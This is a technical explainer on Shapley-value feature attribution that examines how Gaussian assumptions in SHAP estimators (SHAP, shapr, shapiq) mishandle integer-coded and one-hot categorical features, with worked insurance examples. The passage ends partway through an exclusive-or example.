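# Gaussian assumptions in SHAP estimators, categorical features, and the estimation of conditional expectations

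## Shapley values and the average prediction when some features are unknown

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in *A value for n-person games* (1953). Since 2010 researchers have also used it to explain individual predictions of machine learning models. The features (the model's input columns, such as a customer's age) are the players, the prediction for one individual is the payoff, and each feature receives a positive or negative share. The best-known version is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

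*Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas, 2020) illustrates Shapley values with a model that prices car insurance from the driver's age and gender, the type of car, the time since its registration, and the number of accidents in the last five years. For one driver, the predicted price is $123.50 a month. The number of accidents raises the prediction, gender and age lower it, and the other two features have little effect.

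Calculating shares like these requires knowing what the model would predict if only some of the features were available. Most models can't make such a prediction directly because they need a value for every feature. SHAP instead averages the model's predictions over possible values of the missing features, and nearly all the difficulty with categorical data comes from computing that average.

### The formula and its axioms

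Take a model with $M$ features. A coalition $S$ is any subset of them, namely the features whose values count as known. A value function $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition, including the empty one. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is then

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket on the right is the change in $v$ when feature $j$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ when all $M$ features are added one at a time in random order. Of the $M!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!$ meet this condition, because the features in $S$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways before $j$ and the remaining features in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways after it. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when $j$ is added first, 1/6 for each of the two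 possible coalitions when it is added second, and 1/3 when it is added last. The weights always sum to 1, so $\phi_j$ is a weighted average of the feature's contributions.

This formula is the only one that satisfies a set of four axioms. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) explain what each axiom means for predictions.

- Efficiency: the Shapley values of all the features add up to the value of the full coalition minus $v(\emptyset)$. For a prediction, that is the gap between this individual's prediction and the average prediction.
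- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. A random forest averages many decision trees, so one can explain the trees separately and average the results.

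The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the payoff that satisfies all four axioms. (Shapley's own list had three, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* records; the first covers both efficiency and dummy.) This uniqueness holds for a given $v$, but the axioms don't determine how to choose $v$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

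### The conditional value function

Write $f$ for the model, $X$ for a random individual from the population and $x$ for the individual whose prediction needs explaining. Lundberg and Lee proposed

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\,],$$

the model's average prediction among individuals who share the known values $x_S$. With every feature known, this is simply $f(x)$. With none known, it is the average prediction over the whole population. Shapley values that use this $v$ are conditional Shapley values. Aas and colleagues note that other summaries, such as the conditional median, could serve too. They keep the mean because it is the guess at $f(x)$ with the smallest expected squared error, given only the features in $S$.

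Write $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$. If these are continuous, the average is an integral over their conditional density:

$$v(S)=\int f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,dx_{\bar S}.$$

A categorical feature has no such density. As Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, point out, a sum has to replace the integral for every discrete or categorical feature. When all the unknown features are categorical,

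$$v(S)=\sum_{x_{\bar S}} f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\;P(X_{\bar S}=x_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S).$$

The sum runs over every combination of categories that the unknown features can take. Each term is the model's prediction for one combination, multiplied by the probability of that combination given the known features. Besides the model's predictions, the formula requires only these conditional probabilities, so the categories do not need to be numbers or to have an order, a mean or a variance. When some unknown features are categorical and others continuous, the formula sums over the categorical features and integrates over the continuous ones.

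### The marginal value function

The marginal value function, which some authors call interventional, drops the condition on the known features:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,].$$

The conditional version weights the unknown values by how often they occur with the known ones, while the marginal version weights them by how often they occur in the whole population. The two agree when the features are independent and generally differ when they are not.

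Both the conditional and the marginal expectation are in use, and researchers dispute which one an explanation should rest on. Some of the confusion goes back to the original paper, in which Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation and introduced feature independence only as an approximation to simplify the computation. But their method estimates the marginal expectation, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) observe in their paper on *shapr*, an R package for conditional Shapley values.

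### A calculation with two features

Suppose an insurer has 100 drivers and a model that predicts a monthly price from two categorical features, the type of car and the region. The table gives the number of drivers and the predicted price for each combination of car type and region. The numbers are invented.

| | City | Suburb | Countryside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car | 10 drivers, 200 dollars | 5 drivers, 160 dollars | 5 drivers, 120 dollars |
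| Family car | 10 drivers, 100 dollars | 25 drivers, 80 dollars | 45 drivers, 80 dollars |

The driver whose price we want to explain has a sports car and lives in the city, so the full coalition has value 200. The average price over all 100 drivers is 100, so $v(\emptyset) = 100$.

Now suppose only the car is known. Of the 20 sports-car drivers, half live in the city, a quarter in the suburbs and a quarter in the countryside, so

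$$v(\{\text{car}\})=0.5\cdot200+0.25\cdot160+0.25\cdot120=170.$$

If only the region is known, half of the 20 city drivers have a sports car and half a family car, which gives $v(\{\text{region}\})=0.5\cdot200+0.5\cdot100=150$.

With two features there are only two orders of arrival, so each contribution has weight 1/2:

$$\phi_{\text{car}}=\tfrac12(170-100)+\tfrac12(200-150)=60,$$
$$\phi_{\text{region}}=\tfrac12(150-100)+\tfrac12(200-170)=40.$$

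The two values add up to 100, the gap between this driver's price and the average, as efficiency requires.

The marginal version uses the same predictions with different weights. Across all 100 drivers, 20% live in the city, 30% in the suburbs and 50% in the countryside, so $v_{\text{marg}}(\{\text{car}\})$ is 148, compared with a conditional value of 170. Only 20% of all drivers have a sports car, so $v_{\text{marg}}(\{\text{region}\})$ is 120, compared with 150. The Shapley values are 64 for the car and 36 for the region, which also add up to 100.

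### KernelSHAP: combining and estimating

With two features one can write out every coalition. But $M$ features have $2^M$ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in Lundberg and Lee's paper, gets around this by turning the Shapley formula into a regression. It finds the numbers $\phi_0,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_M$ that minimise

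$$\sum_{S}k(M,|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2,\qquad k(M,|S|)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

This is weighted least squares with one data point per coalition. The response is $v(S)$, and the predictors are 0/1 indicators of which features belong to $S$. The weight $k$ is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces an exact fit there, so $\phi_0$ must equal $v(\emptyset)$ and all the $\phi$ values must sum to $f(x)$. In the insurance example, these constraints fix $\phi_0=100$ and $\phi_{\text{car}}+\phi_{\text{region}}=100$. Minimising $(\phi_{\text{car}}-70)^2+(\phi_{\text{region}}-50)^2$ under these constraints again gives $\phi_{\text{car}}=60$ and $\phi_{\text{region}}=40$.

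The regression form helps because one can fit it on a sample of coalitions. The weights are very uneven. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five, so KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to $k$ and leaves most of them out. Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement improves the estimates with little extra computation. Jullum and colleagues report that, in their experiments, pairing together with corrected weights matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% of the coalitions. *PolySHAP* (2026) helps explain why pairing works so well by proving that paired KernelSHAP is equivalent to a regression that also includes interactions between pairs of features.

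All of this takes the $v(S)$ as given, but estimating them is a separate problem. Aas and colleagues divide KernelSHAP into a method for estimating each $v(S)$ and a method for combining them into Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar division, comparing 24 algorithms by how they remove features and how they keep the computation tractable.

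For the estimating part, KernelSHAP uses Monte Carlo estimation, meaning that it samples the unknown features many times and averages the model's predictions:

$$\hat v(S)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f\bigl(x_S,\,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

Taking the values $x^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ from rows of the training data without regard to $x_S$ approximates the marginal value function. Approximating the conditional one requires samples from the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. That distribution is rarely available and differs from coalition to coalition; with ten features there are 1,022 coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones. Some estimators make the task manageable by treating all the features as jointly Gaussian. This assumption and the methods that replace it concern only the estimation of $v(S)$, and better sampling of coalitions does not correct a bad estimate of $v(S)$.

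Checking the efficiency axiom doesn't reveal an estimation error either. Suppose an estimator returns 190 for $v(\{\text{car}\})$ in the insurance example, instead of the correct 170. The Shapley values become 70 and 30. They still sum to 100 because the sum depends only on the values of the empty and full coalitions, which the estimator got right.

### Types of feature and how to encode them

A continuous feature, such as age, can take any value in a range. A categorical feature takes one of a finite set of categories. It is nominal if the categories have no natural order, like country of birth, and ordinal if they have an order but no definite distances between them, like a health rating of poor, fair or good. A dataset with both continuous and categorical columns has mixed features. For example, in the mixed insurance data of Redelmeier and colleagues, age and time since registration are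 continuous, gender and type of car are categorical, and the number of accidents is a discrete count.

The sum that defines $v(S)$ can use category names directly, but many models need numeric inputs, as does any estimator that computes means and covariances. In practice, people therefore convert the names to numbers.

Integer coding replaces each category with a whole number and keeps a single column. The Python library scikit-learn does this with `OrdinalEncoder`, a misleading name when the categories are nominal. By default, it numbers the categories alphabetically. *Encoding of categorical variables*, a lesson from a scikit-learn course by the French computer science institute Inria, applies this to US census data with 48,842 rows. The education column has 16 levels. In alphabetical order, counting from 0, a doctorate gets code 10, a high-school diploma 11, a master's degree 12 and preschool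 13. Arithmetic on these codes is meaningless, since the average of a doctorate and a master's degree would be a high-school diploma. According to Inria, misordered codes harm linear models but not tree-based ones. A tree-based model can therefore predict well from a column whose mean and covariances are meaningless.

One-hot encoding replaces the column with several 0/1 columns, called dummies, one for each category. A person with a doctorate has a 1 in the doctorate column and a 0 in the other fifteen. Some practitioners, including Redelmeier and colleagues, leave out one category, so $L$ categories become $L-1$ columns and a row of zeros represents the omitted category. One-hot encoding avoids the false order but adds many columns. The eight categorical columns of the census data become 102, including 42 for country of origin. The new columns from the same feature also depend on one another,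 since a 1 in any of them means a 0 in all the others.

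## Which SHAP software assumes independent or Gaussian features

Whether integer codes and dummies distort the estimate of $v(S)$ depends on how the software fills in the unknown features. KernelSHAP assumes that the known features are independent of the unknown ones. It does not assume that the features are Gaussian, though many people think it does. Software introduces the Gaussian assumption to account for dependence between features.

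### What KernelSHAP assumes

Aas and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP assumes independence in only one step, when it samples training rows without regard to the known features. It does not require Gaussian features and computes no covariances, so a column can be skewed, have two peaks or consist of category codes. Every value it takes from the training data belongs to a real individual.

KernelSHAP can, however, combine feature values that never occur together in the data. If no sports-car driver in the insurance example lived in the countryside, KernelSHAP would still assign nearly half of its sports cars to the countryside.

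Neither assumption implies the other. Gaussian features can be strongly correlated, and two independent categorical features are not Gaussian. The name Kernel SHAP may add to the confusion, since "kernel" here means the coalition weights $k(M,|S|)$, not a Gaussian kernel. If all the unknown values come from the same training row, the independence assumption applies only between the known and unknown features, because the unknown values keep their dependence on one another. The `MarginalImputer` class in the Python library shapiq has an option to sample whole rows.

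The best-known implementation is `KernelExplainer` in the SHAP library, Lundberg and Lee's own Python package. According to the SHAP documentation, it simulates a missing feature by substituting the feature's values from a background dataset. This dataset can be the whole training set for small problems, but for larger ones the documentation suggests a single reference row or a k-means summary. If the single row is all zeros, a missing integer-coded categorical feature takes the category with code 0, and a missing one-hot feature with a dummy for every category takes no category. This problem comes from the choice of background row, not from a distributional assumption.

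Jullum and colleagues reviewed the available Python and R packages and found that almost all estimate only marginal Shapley values.

### Conditioning a multivariate Gaussian

Aas and colleagues introduced the Gaussian approach. They changed only the distribution from which KernelSHAP samples, and proposed four replacements: a multivariate Gaussian; a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's own distribution and models only the dependence between features as Gaussian; a weighting of training rows by their similarity to the individual being explained; and a combination of the weighting with one of the Gaussian methods.

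The multivariate Gaussian is attractive because a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describe it completely. With ten features, these contain 10 means and 55 distinct variances and covariances. These 65 numbers determine the conditional distributions for all 1,022 coalitions except the empty and full ones.

To see how, split the mean and covariance into blocks for the known features $S$ and the unknown features $\bar S$:

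$$\mu=\begin{pmatrix}\mu_S\\ \mu_{\bar S}\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma_{SS}&\Sigma_{S\bar S}\\ \Sigma_{\bar SS}&\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $B=\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$, which holds the coefficients of a linear regression of the unknown features on the known ones, and let $R$ be what this regression leaves unexplained:

$$R=X_{\bar S}-\mu_{\bar S}-B\,(X_S-\mu_S).$$

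$R$ has mean zero, and its covariance with the known features is $\Sigma_{\bar SS}-B\,\Sigma_{SS}=0$. Since $X$ is jointly Gaussian, $R$ and $X_S$ are jointly Gaussian too, and jointly Gaussian vectors with zero covariance are independent. Fixing $X_S=x_S$ therefore leaves the distribution of $R$ unchanged. Solving the definition of $R$ for $X_{\bar S}$ shows that, given $x_S$, the unknown features are Gaussian with mean

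$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S)$$

and with the covariance of $R$, which is

$$\Sigma_{\bar S\mid S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

In this derivation, only the step from zero covariance to independence requires the Gaussian assumption. The algebra before it works for any numeric columns with an invertible $\Sigma_{SS}$. For such columns, $\mu_{\bar S\mid S}$ is the best linear predictor of the unknown features, meaning the linear function of the known features with the smallest mean squared error. Without the Gaussian assumption, the true conditional mean may not be linear in $x_S$, and the spread around it may vary with $x_S$.

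The formulas simplify when there is one known and one unknown feature. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drivers have an average age of 45 with a standard deviation of 15, that they drive an average of 12,000 km a year with a standard deviation of 4,000 km, and that the correlation between age and distance is −0.5. A driver aged 60 is one standard deviation above the average age, so the conditional mean distance is $12{,}000-0.5\cdot4{,}000=10{,}000$ km. The conditional standard deviation is $4{,}000\cdot\sqrt{1-0.5^2}$, or about 3,460 km. For a driver aged 30, the mean is 14,000 km and the standard deviation is the same.

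Even with a continuous feature the fit is imperfect. For the 60-year-old, about one draw in 500 from this Gaussian is a negative distance.

### From the formulas to an estimate

An estimator built on these formulas goes through five steps.

1. Estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ with the sample mean and sample covariance matrix of the training data.
2. For a coalition $S$, take the relevant blocks and compute $\mu_{\bar S\mid S}$ and $\Sigma_{\bar S\mid S}$ at the individual's known values.
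3. Draw $K$ samples of the unknown features. The usual way is to factor the conditional covariance as $LL^\top$ with $L$ lower triangular (a Cholesky factorisation), draw a vector $z$ of independent standard normal numbers, and compute $\mu_{\bar S\mid S}+Lz$.
4. Put the known values $x_S$ next to each sample and run the model on the $K$ completed rows.
5. Average the $K$ predictions. The result is $\hat v(S)$.

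After repeating the last four steps for every coalition, the software combines the estimates into Shapley values exactly as KernelSHAP does.

By default, shapr draws 1,000 samples per coalition, the number Aas and colleagues used in their experiments, and shapiq draws 100. If the predictions for the completed rows have a standard deviation of 40 dollars, their average has a standard error of 4 dollars with 100 samples and about 1.3 dollars with 1,000. More samples reduce this noise but don't correct errors caused by fitting the wrong distribution.

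The original evidence for the method comes from continuous data. In their three-feature simulations, Aas and colleagues drew the features from a Gaussian distribution, a skewed and heavy-tailed distribution, or a mixture with two peaks, and explained both a linear model and a boosted tree model (XGBoost) for each. With Gaussian features and a linear model, the original KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but every alternative outperformed it when they were correlated. Aas and colleagues also found that weighting training rows by similarity worked very well when only a few features were known, and that the Gaussian and copula methods were better when more were known. None of these simulations included a categorical feature, so they provide no evidence about integer codes or dummies.

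### The SHAP library: LinearExplainer and the Impute masker

In the SHAP library, the Gaussian assumption appears in `LinearExplainer`, the class for linear models $f(x)=b+\beta x$. The class has two modes. In the interventional mode, according to the SHAP documentation, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is $\beta_j$ times the difference between $x_j$ and the feature's average. The `correlation_dependent` mode estimates conditional Shapley values and, according to SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation*, assumes that the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution.

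This mode does not need to sample any feature values. Because the model is linear,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=b+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid X_S=x_S],$$

so only the conditional mean matters, and the formula for $\mu_{\bar S\mid S}$ supplies it. The conditional covariance drops out. For a linear model, then, the Gaussian assumption is stronger than necessary. The attributions are right whenever the conditional means are linear in the known features, whatever the shape of the distribution.

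The class samples only the order in which features join the coalition. It averages the contributions over random orders, 1,000 by default, and stores the result as a matrix $T$. It then computes any individual's Shapley values with a single matrix multiplication, $T(x-\mu)$.

A small case shows how this mode differs from the interventional one. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and a model that uses only the first, $f(x)=\beta x_1$. The conditional values are $v(\{1\})=\beta x_1$ and $v(\{2\})=\beta\rho x_2$, which gives

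$$\phi_1=\beta x_1-\tfrac12\beta\rho x_2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\beta\rho x_2.$$

With $\beta=10$, $\rho=0.8$ and both features equal to 1, the first feature gets 6 and the second gets 4, although the model never uses the second. The interventional mode gives 10 and 0. The correlation $\rho$ determines the split between 6 and 4, and the software computes $\rho$ from whatever numbers are in the two columns.

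`LinearExplainer` has no way of knowing whether those numbers are measurements or codes. It uses only the mean and covariance of the background data, and the user can supply these two directly instead of the data. An older copy of the source file, SHAP's *_linear.py*, contains no check for categorical columns. It does contain three safeguards against redundant ones. The code drops columns that barely vary, merges columns whose correlation is 1, and adds $10^{-6}$ to every variance if the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is still below $10^{-7}$. (An eigenvalue of zero means that some weighted sum of the columns is constant, in which case the matrix has no inverse.)

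One-hot encoding with a dummy for every category always produces such a constant sum, because the dummies of one feature add up to 1. Merging does not remove it, because even the two dummies of a binary feature have correlation −1, not 1. The older code therefore leaves them separate and adjusts the variances.

SHAP 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, made `LinearExplainer` warn when the covariance matrix is singular (has no inverse), according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). The notes for the 0.53.0 release candidate of September 2026 list no further change to the class. The warning responds to redundant features, whether or not they are categorical. A full set of dummies should trigger it. Leaving out one category per feature removes the redundancy, and integer coding a feature doesn't create any, so a user who does either may see no warning.

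The library is phasing out the `feature_perturbation` option, which selects between the two modes, in favor of a separate object called a masker, which determines how to fill in hidden features. The `Independent` and `Partition` maskers give interventional values, and the `Impute` masker gives conditional ones. According to its SHAP documentation page, `Impute` accepts either a dataset or a mean and covariance, uses a method called `linear` by default, and fills in missing values from their correlations with the observed ones. It has no argument for marking a column as categorical.

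Switching from the old option to the masker should not change the results. In the older source file, choosing `correlation_dependent` creates an `Impute` masker, and passing an `Impute` masker turns on the correlation-dependent calculation. If the user chooses neither, that code defaults to the interventional mode.

### shapr

The R package shapr implements the method of Aas and colleagues as its `gaussian` approach. The package has no default, so users must choose one of its ten approaches. Jullum and colleagues, who describe version 1.0.8, recommend `gaussian` for "well-behaved unimodal data", meaning data with a single peak. Integer codes for nominal categories seldom fit that description, because the number of peaks depends on the order of the codes, which is arbitrary.

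When every feature is categorical, shapr offers a separate `categorical` approach, which counts how often each combination of categories occurs and computes the sum over categories directly. shapr also has an `independence` approach that reproduces the marginal values of KernelSHAP, but its developers keep it for reference and advise against using it. Python users can call the same estimators through the shaprpy wrapper.

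In their review of other packages, Jullum and colleagues name shapiq as the only other library with any support for conditional Shapley values, through a tree-based regression. The shapiq documentation now also lists a `GaussianImputer` and a `GaussianCopulaImputer`. The review omits the correlation-dependent mode of `LinearExplainer`, which is also meant to estimate conditional values, but only for linear models.

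### shapiq

An imputer in shapiq is a class that fills in the features outside a coalition. `GaussianImputer` follows the five steps above closely, but departs from common practice for the empty coalition, where it averages the model's predictions over rows drawn from the fitted Gaussian instead of rows of the data. If the Gaussian fits badly, even the baseline $v(\emptyset)$ can be wrong, and so can the total that the Shapley values divide among the features. In shapr, users supply the baseline themselves, and Jullum and colleagues recommend the mean response in the training data.

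Of the three libraries, shapiq is the most explicit about categorical data. According to its documentation, the `GaussianImputer` class supports only continuous features and cannot be used on datasets with categorical or binary ones. The class raises a `CategoricalFeatureError` if it detects even one such feature.

shapiq's detection of categorical features is cruder than the documentation suggests. The source code flags a column of the background data as categorical only if it contains a text value or has at most two distinct values. According to a comment in the code, columns with so few values are probably binary features or dummies. The constructor has no argument for declaring a column categorical.

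An integer-coded feature with three or more categories therefore passes. The region column from the insurance example fails the first test if it is stored as text, and fails the second if it is split into three dummies, because each dummy contains only zeros and ones. But if City, Countryside and Suburb are coded as 0, 1 and 2, the column has three distinct numeric values, so the code treats it as continuous and the sampler fills in regions such as 0.6 or 2.3. The census data's education column, with its 16 codes, also passes.

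This gap matters in practice because categorical columns are most likely to get through as integer codes. Users have often replaced the text with codes before the data reach the imputer, so the test for text does not detect these columns. Anyone who relies on the error message should first count the categories in the original data.

A second weakness concerns the covariance matrix. If its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ is at or below $10^{-6}$, the code replaces the matrix with

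$$\Sigma+(10^{-6}-\lambda_{\min})\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This raises every eigenvalue by the same amount and brings the smallest up to $10^{-6}$, so that the inverse and the Cholesky factor exist. The code issues no warning when it does this.

The adjustment is often harmless. If two columns with variance 1 are exact copies of each other, the standard deviation of one given the other is only about 0.0014 after the adjustment, but the user never learns that the columns are redundant.

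But the threshold doesn't account for the features' units. For example, a rate with a standard deviation of 0.0005 and little or no correlation with the other features has a variance of $2.5\cdot10^{-7}$, which is below the threshold even though the rate isn't redundant. The adjustment raises the variance to about $10^{-6}$, which doubles the standard deviation and halves any correlations the feature has. Rescaling such columns before fitting avoids this.

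The `GaussianCopulaImputer` is a subclass of `GaussianImputer`. For marginal values, shapiq offers the `MarginalImputer`, which makes no Gaussian assumption.

### The estimators side by side

The table covers the estimators above. It leaves out TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree-based models that takes its averages from the trees themselves.

| Estimator | Assumption about the features | Treatment of categorical columns |
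|---|---|---|
| SHAP library, `KernelExplainer` | Known and unknown features are independent | Fills in values from the background data |
| SHAP library, `LinearExplainer` with `Independent` masker | Known and unknown features are independent | Uses the average of the codes or dummies |
| SHAP library, `LinearExplainer` with `Impute` masker | Multivariate Gaussian | Uses the mean and covariance of the codes or dummies; warns only if the covariance matrix is singular (from version 0.52.0) |
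| shapr, `independence` | Known and unknown features are independent | Fills in values from the training data |
| shapr, `gaussian` | Multivariate Gaussian | Has no separate formula for categories |
| shapr, `categorical` | No particular distribution | Counts combinations; requires every feature to be categorical |
| shapiq, `MarginalImputer` | Known and unknown features are independent | Fills in values from the background data |
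| shapiq, `GaussianImputer` | Multivariate Gaussian | Rejects text and columns with at most two distinct values; accepts integer codes with three or more |

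## How the Gaussian formulas go wrong on categorical columns

If a library's checks accept an integer code or a dummy variable, the Gaussian formulas treat it as a continuous measurement. Olsen and colleagues call the lack of support for categorical features a major drawback of such methods and mention numerical encoding as a possible workaround. How well that works depends on the encoding, the dependence between the features, and the model.

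Three errors can occur. Integer codes put the categories in an arbitrary order, and the covariances change with that order. Dummy variables avoid this problem, but a covariance matrix describes columns only in pairs, so it misses interactions, where one feature depends on the combination of two others. Even when the formulas give the right conditional mean, the samples follow a bell curve around it, which produces rows with 0.4 of a category or with two categories at once. Arbitrary codes and missed interactions can distort the attributions of any model, but the wrong spread around the mean matters only for nonlinear models.

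### What the Gaussian conditional mean estimates

Take one unknown column $Y$ and write $m(x_S)$ for its Gaussian conditional mean. Whatever the distribution, the prediction error $R=Y-m(X_S)$ has mean zero and zero covariance with every known column. Now let $\ell$ be any other linear function of the known columns. Then $Y-\ell=R+(m-\ell)$, and since $m-\ell$ is itself linear in the known columns, it is uncorrelated with $R$. Squaring and averaging gives

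$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-\ell)^2]=\mathbb{E}[R^2]+\mathbb{E}[(m-\ell)^2],$$

which is smallest when $\ell=m$. The Gaussian conditional mean is therefore the best linear predictor of $Y$, whatever the distribution of the data.

The true conditional mean, $g(x_S)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$, need not be linear. Its error $Y-g$ averages zero at every value of the known features, so it is uncorrelated with any function of them, linear or not. *Making Regression Make Sense*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, uses this to prove that $g$ has the smallest mean squared error of all functions. The same step gives, for any linear $\ell$,

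$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-\ell)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(Y-g)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(g-\ell)^2].$$

Only the last term depends on $\ell$, so $m$ minimises that term too. This makes $m$ the linear function closest to the true conditional mean $g$, a result given in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on regression. The two are equal exactly when $g$ is linear. Otherwise, the gap can be large for combinations of values that few individuals have, because closeness is averaged over the population.

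For a linear model, linear conditional means are enough. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) derived the method behind the correlation-dependent mode of `LinearExplainer` in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They assumed Gaussian features because these means are hard to estimate in general, and the Gaussian formula supplies them. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) point out in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* that the same formula holds for every elliptical distribution, including the heavy-tailed multivariate t. But their examples are all continuous, and with a categorical column the conditional means have to be linear for some other reason.

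The average prediction of a nonlinear model generally depends on the whole conditional distribution of the unknown features. Suppose two distributions of these features have the same mean and covariance but give different probabilities to some set of values. A model that predicts 1 inside that set and 0 outside it, the kind of rule decision trees are built from, has a different average prediction under each distribution.

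### Arbitrary codes

Suppose a region is a, b or c with equal probability, and a second feature $B$ equals 1 exactly when the region is b. The model is $f=10B$. For an individual in region b the prediction is 10, and the average prediction is 10/3. Knowing either feature settles the other, so $v(\{\text{region}\})=v(\{B\})=10$, and each feature gets

$$\tfrac12\left(10-\tfrac{10}{3}\right)+\tfrac12(10-10)=3.33.$$

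If a, b and c are coded 1, 2 and 3, the average code is 2, the average of $B$ is 1/3, and the average of their product is 2/3, because the product is 2 in region b and zero elsewhere. The covariance is $2/3-2\cdot1/3=0$. Under the Gaussian formula, the region therefore carries no information about $B$, and $v(\{\text{region}\})$ is 3.33, the same as when no feature is known. The region gets a SHAP value of 0 and $B$ gets 6.67.

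Suppose instead that b has code 3 and c has code 2. The covariance is now 1/3 and the variance of the codes is 2/3, so the formula predicts

$$\mathbb{E}[B\mid\text{code}]=\tfrac13+\tfrac12(\text{code}-2).$$

For region b this is 5/6, which makes $v(\{\text{region}\})$ equal to 8.33. For the region with code 1 it is −1/6, a negative probability.

| Codes for a, b, c | $v(\{\text{region}\})$ | Shapley value of region | Shapley value of $B$ |
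|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.33 | 0 | 6.67 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 8.33 | 2.5 | 4.17 |

The data and the model are the same in every row. If codes are assigned alphabetically, renaming region b to "z" would raise its attribution from 0 to 2.5. The attributions sum to the correct 6.67 in every row, and neither `LinearExplainer` nor shapiq's `GaussianImputer` would flag the region column.

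No three different codes give exactly the right answer, because a straight line can't be 0 at two different codes and 1 at another. Some come close, such as coding a as 1, c as 2 and b as 100, which gives the region 3.33 to two decimals. But these codes make a and c almost indistinguishable, so they would fail badly for a feature that marked region c instead.

The covariance is zero because $B$ is symmetric around the middle code. With the codes centred at −1, 0 and 1, $B$ is one minus the square of the code, so the best-fitting line is flat. UChicago Pol Methods' *The CEF and Best Linear Predictor* gives a continuous example, in which $X$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and $Y$ is $X^2$ plus noise that grows with the distance from zero. In a simulation with 5,000 draws, the linear predictor had a mean squared error of 0.401, no better than ignoring $X$, while the true conditional mean had an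 error of 0.312.

The problem is milder for ordinal features, because their order is real. But coding poor, fair and good health as 1, 2 and 3 still forces the conditional mean to change by the same amount at each step. The textbook chapter *Linear regression* makes the same point with voters' party. Coding Democrats, Republicans and Independents as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that their average waiting times at the polls differ by equal steps, which is probably false.

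### Missed interactions

One-hot encoding repairs the region example. With a as the omitted category, the dummies $D_b$ and $D_c$ replace the codes, and the conditional mean of $B$ is simply $D_b$, which is linear. The same holds for any single feature with $L$ categories. If $g_1,\dots,g_L$ are the averages of the unknown column in the $L$ groups, then

$$g_1+\sum_{l=2}^{L}(g_l-g_1)\,D_l$$

passes through all of them, and no assumption about the distribution is necessary. In a simulated example from UChicago Pol Methods, average approval is 59.6 among Democrats, 50.7 among Independents and 45.9 among Republicans. A regression on dummies returns an intercept of 59.6 and coefficients of −8.9 and −13.7, which are the differences from the Democrats.

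The region and $B$ then get 3.33 each, provided the region's two dummies enter the coalition together. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that treating dummies as one group preserves the Shapley value of the original feature. The next section covers the different case where each dummy gets its own value.

This repair is complete only when the coalition contains a single categorical feature. With two known binary features $x_1$ and $x_2$ there are four groups, and *Linear regression* shows that the conditional mean has the form

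$$\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\beta_3x_1x_2.$$

The coefficient $\beta_3$ measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the other. The Gaussian formula has no term for the product $x_1x_2$, so it gives the best fit possible without that term. With $p$ binary features, a full description includes products of every order and has $2^p$ coefficients, while the Gaussian formula has only $p+1$. For ten features, the full description has 1,024 coefficients and the Gaussian formula has 11.

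The exclusive-or is the extreme case. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coin flips, let $X_3$ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree, and let the model be $f=X_3$. Any two of the three features are independent, so every covariance between them is zero, but any two determine the third. For an individual with values (1, 0, 1), the prediction is 1.

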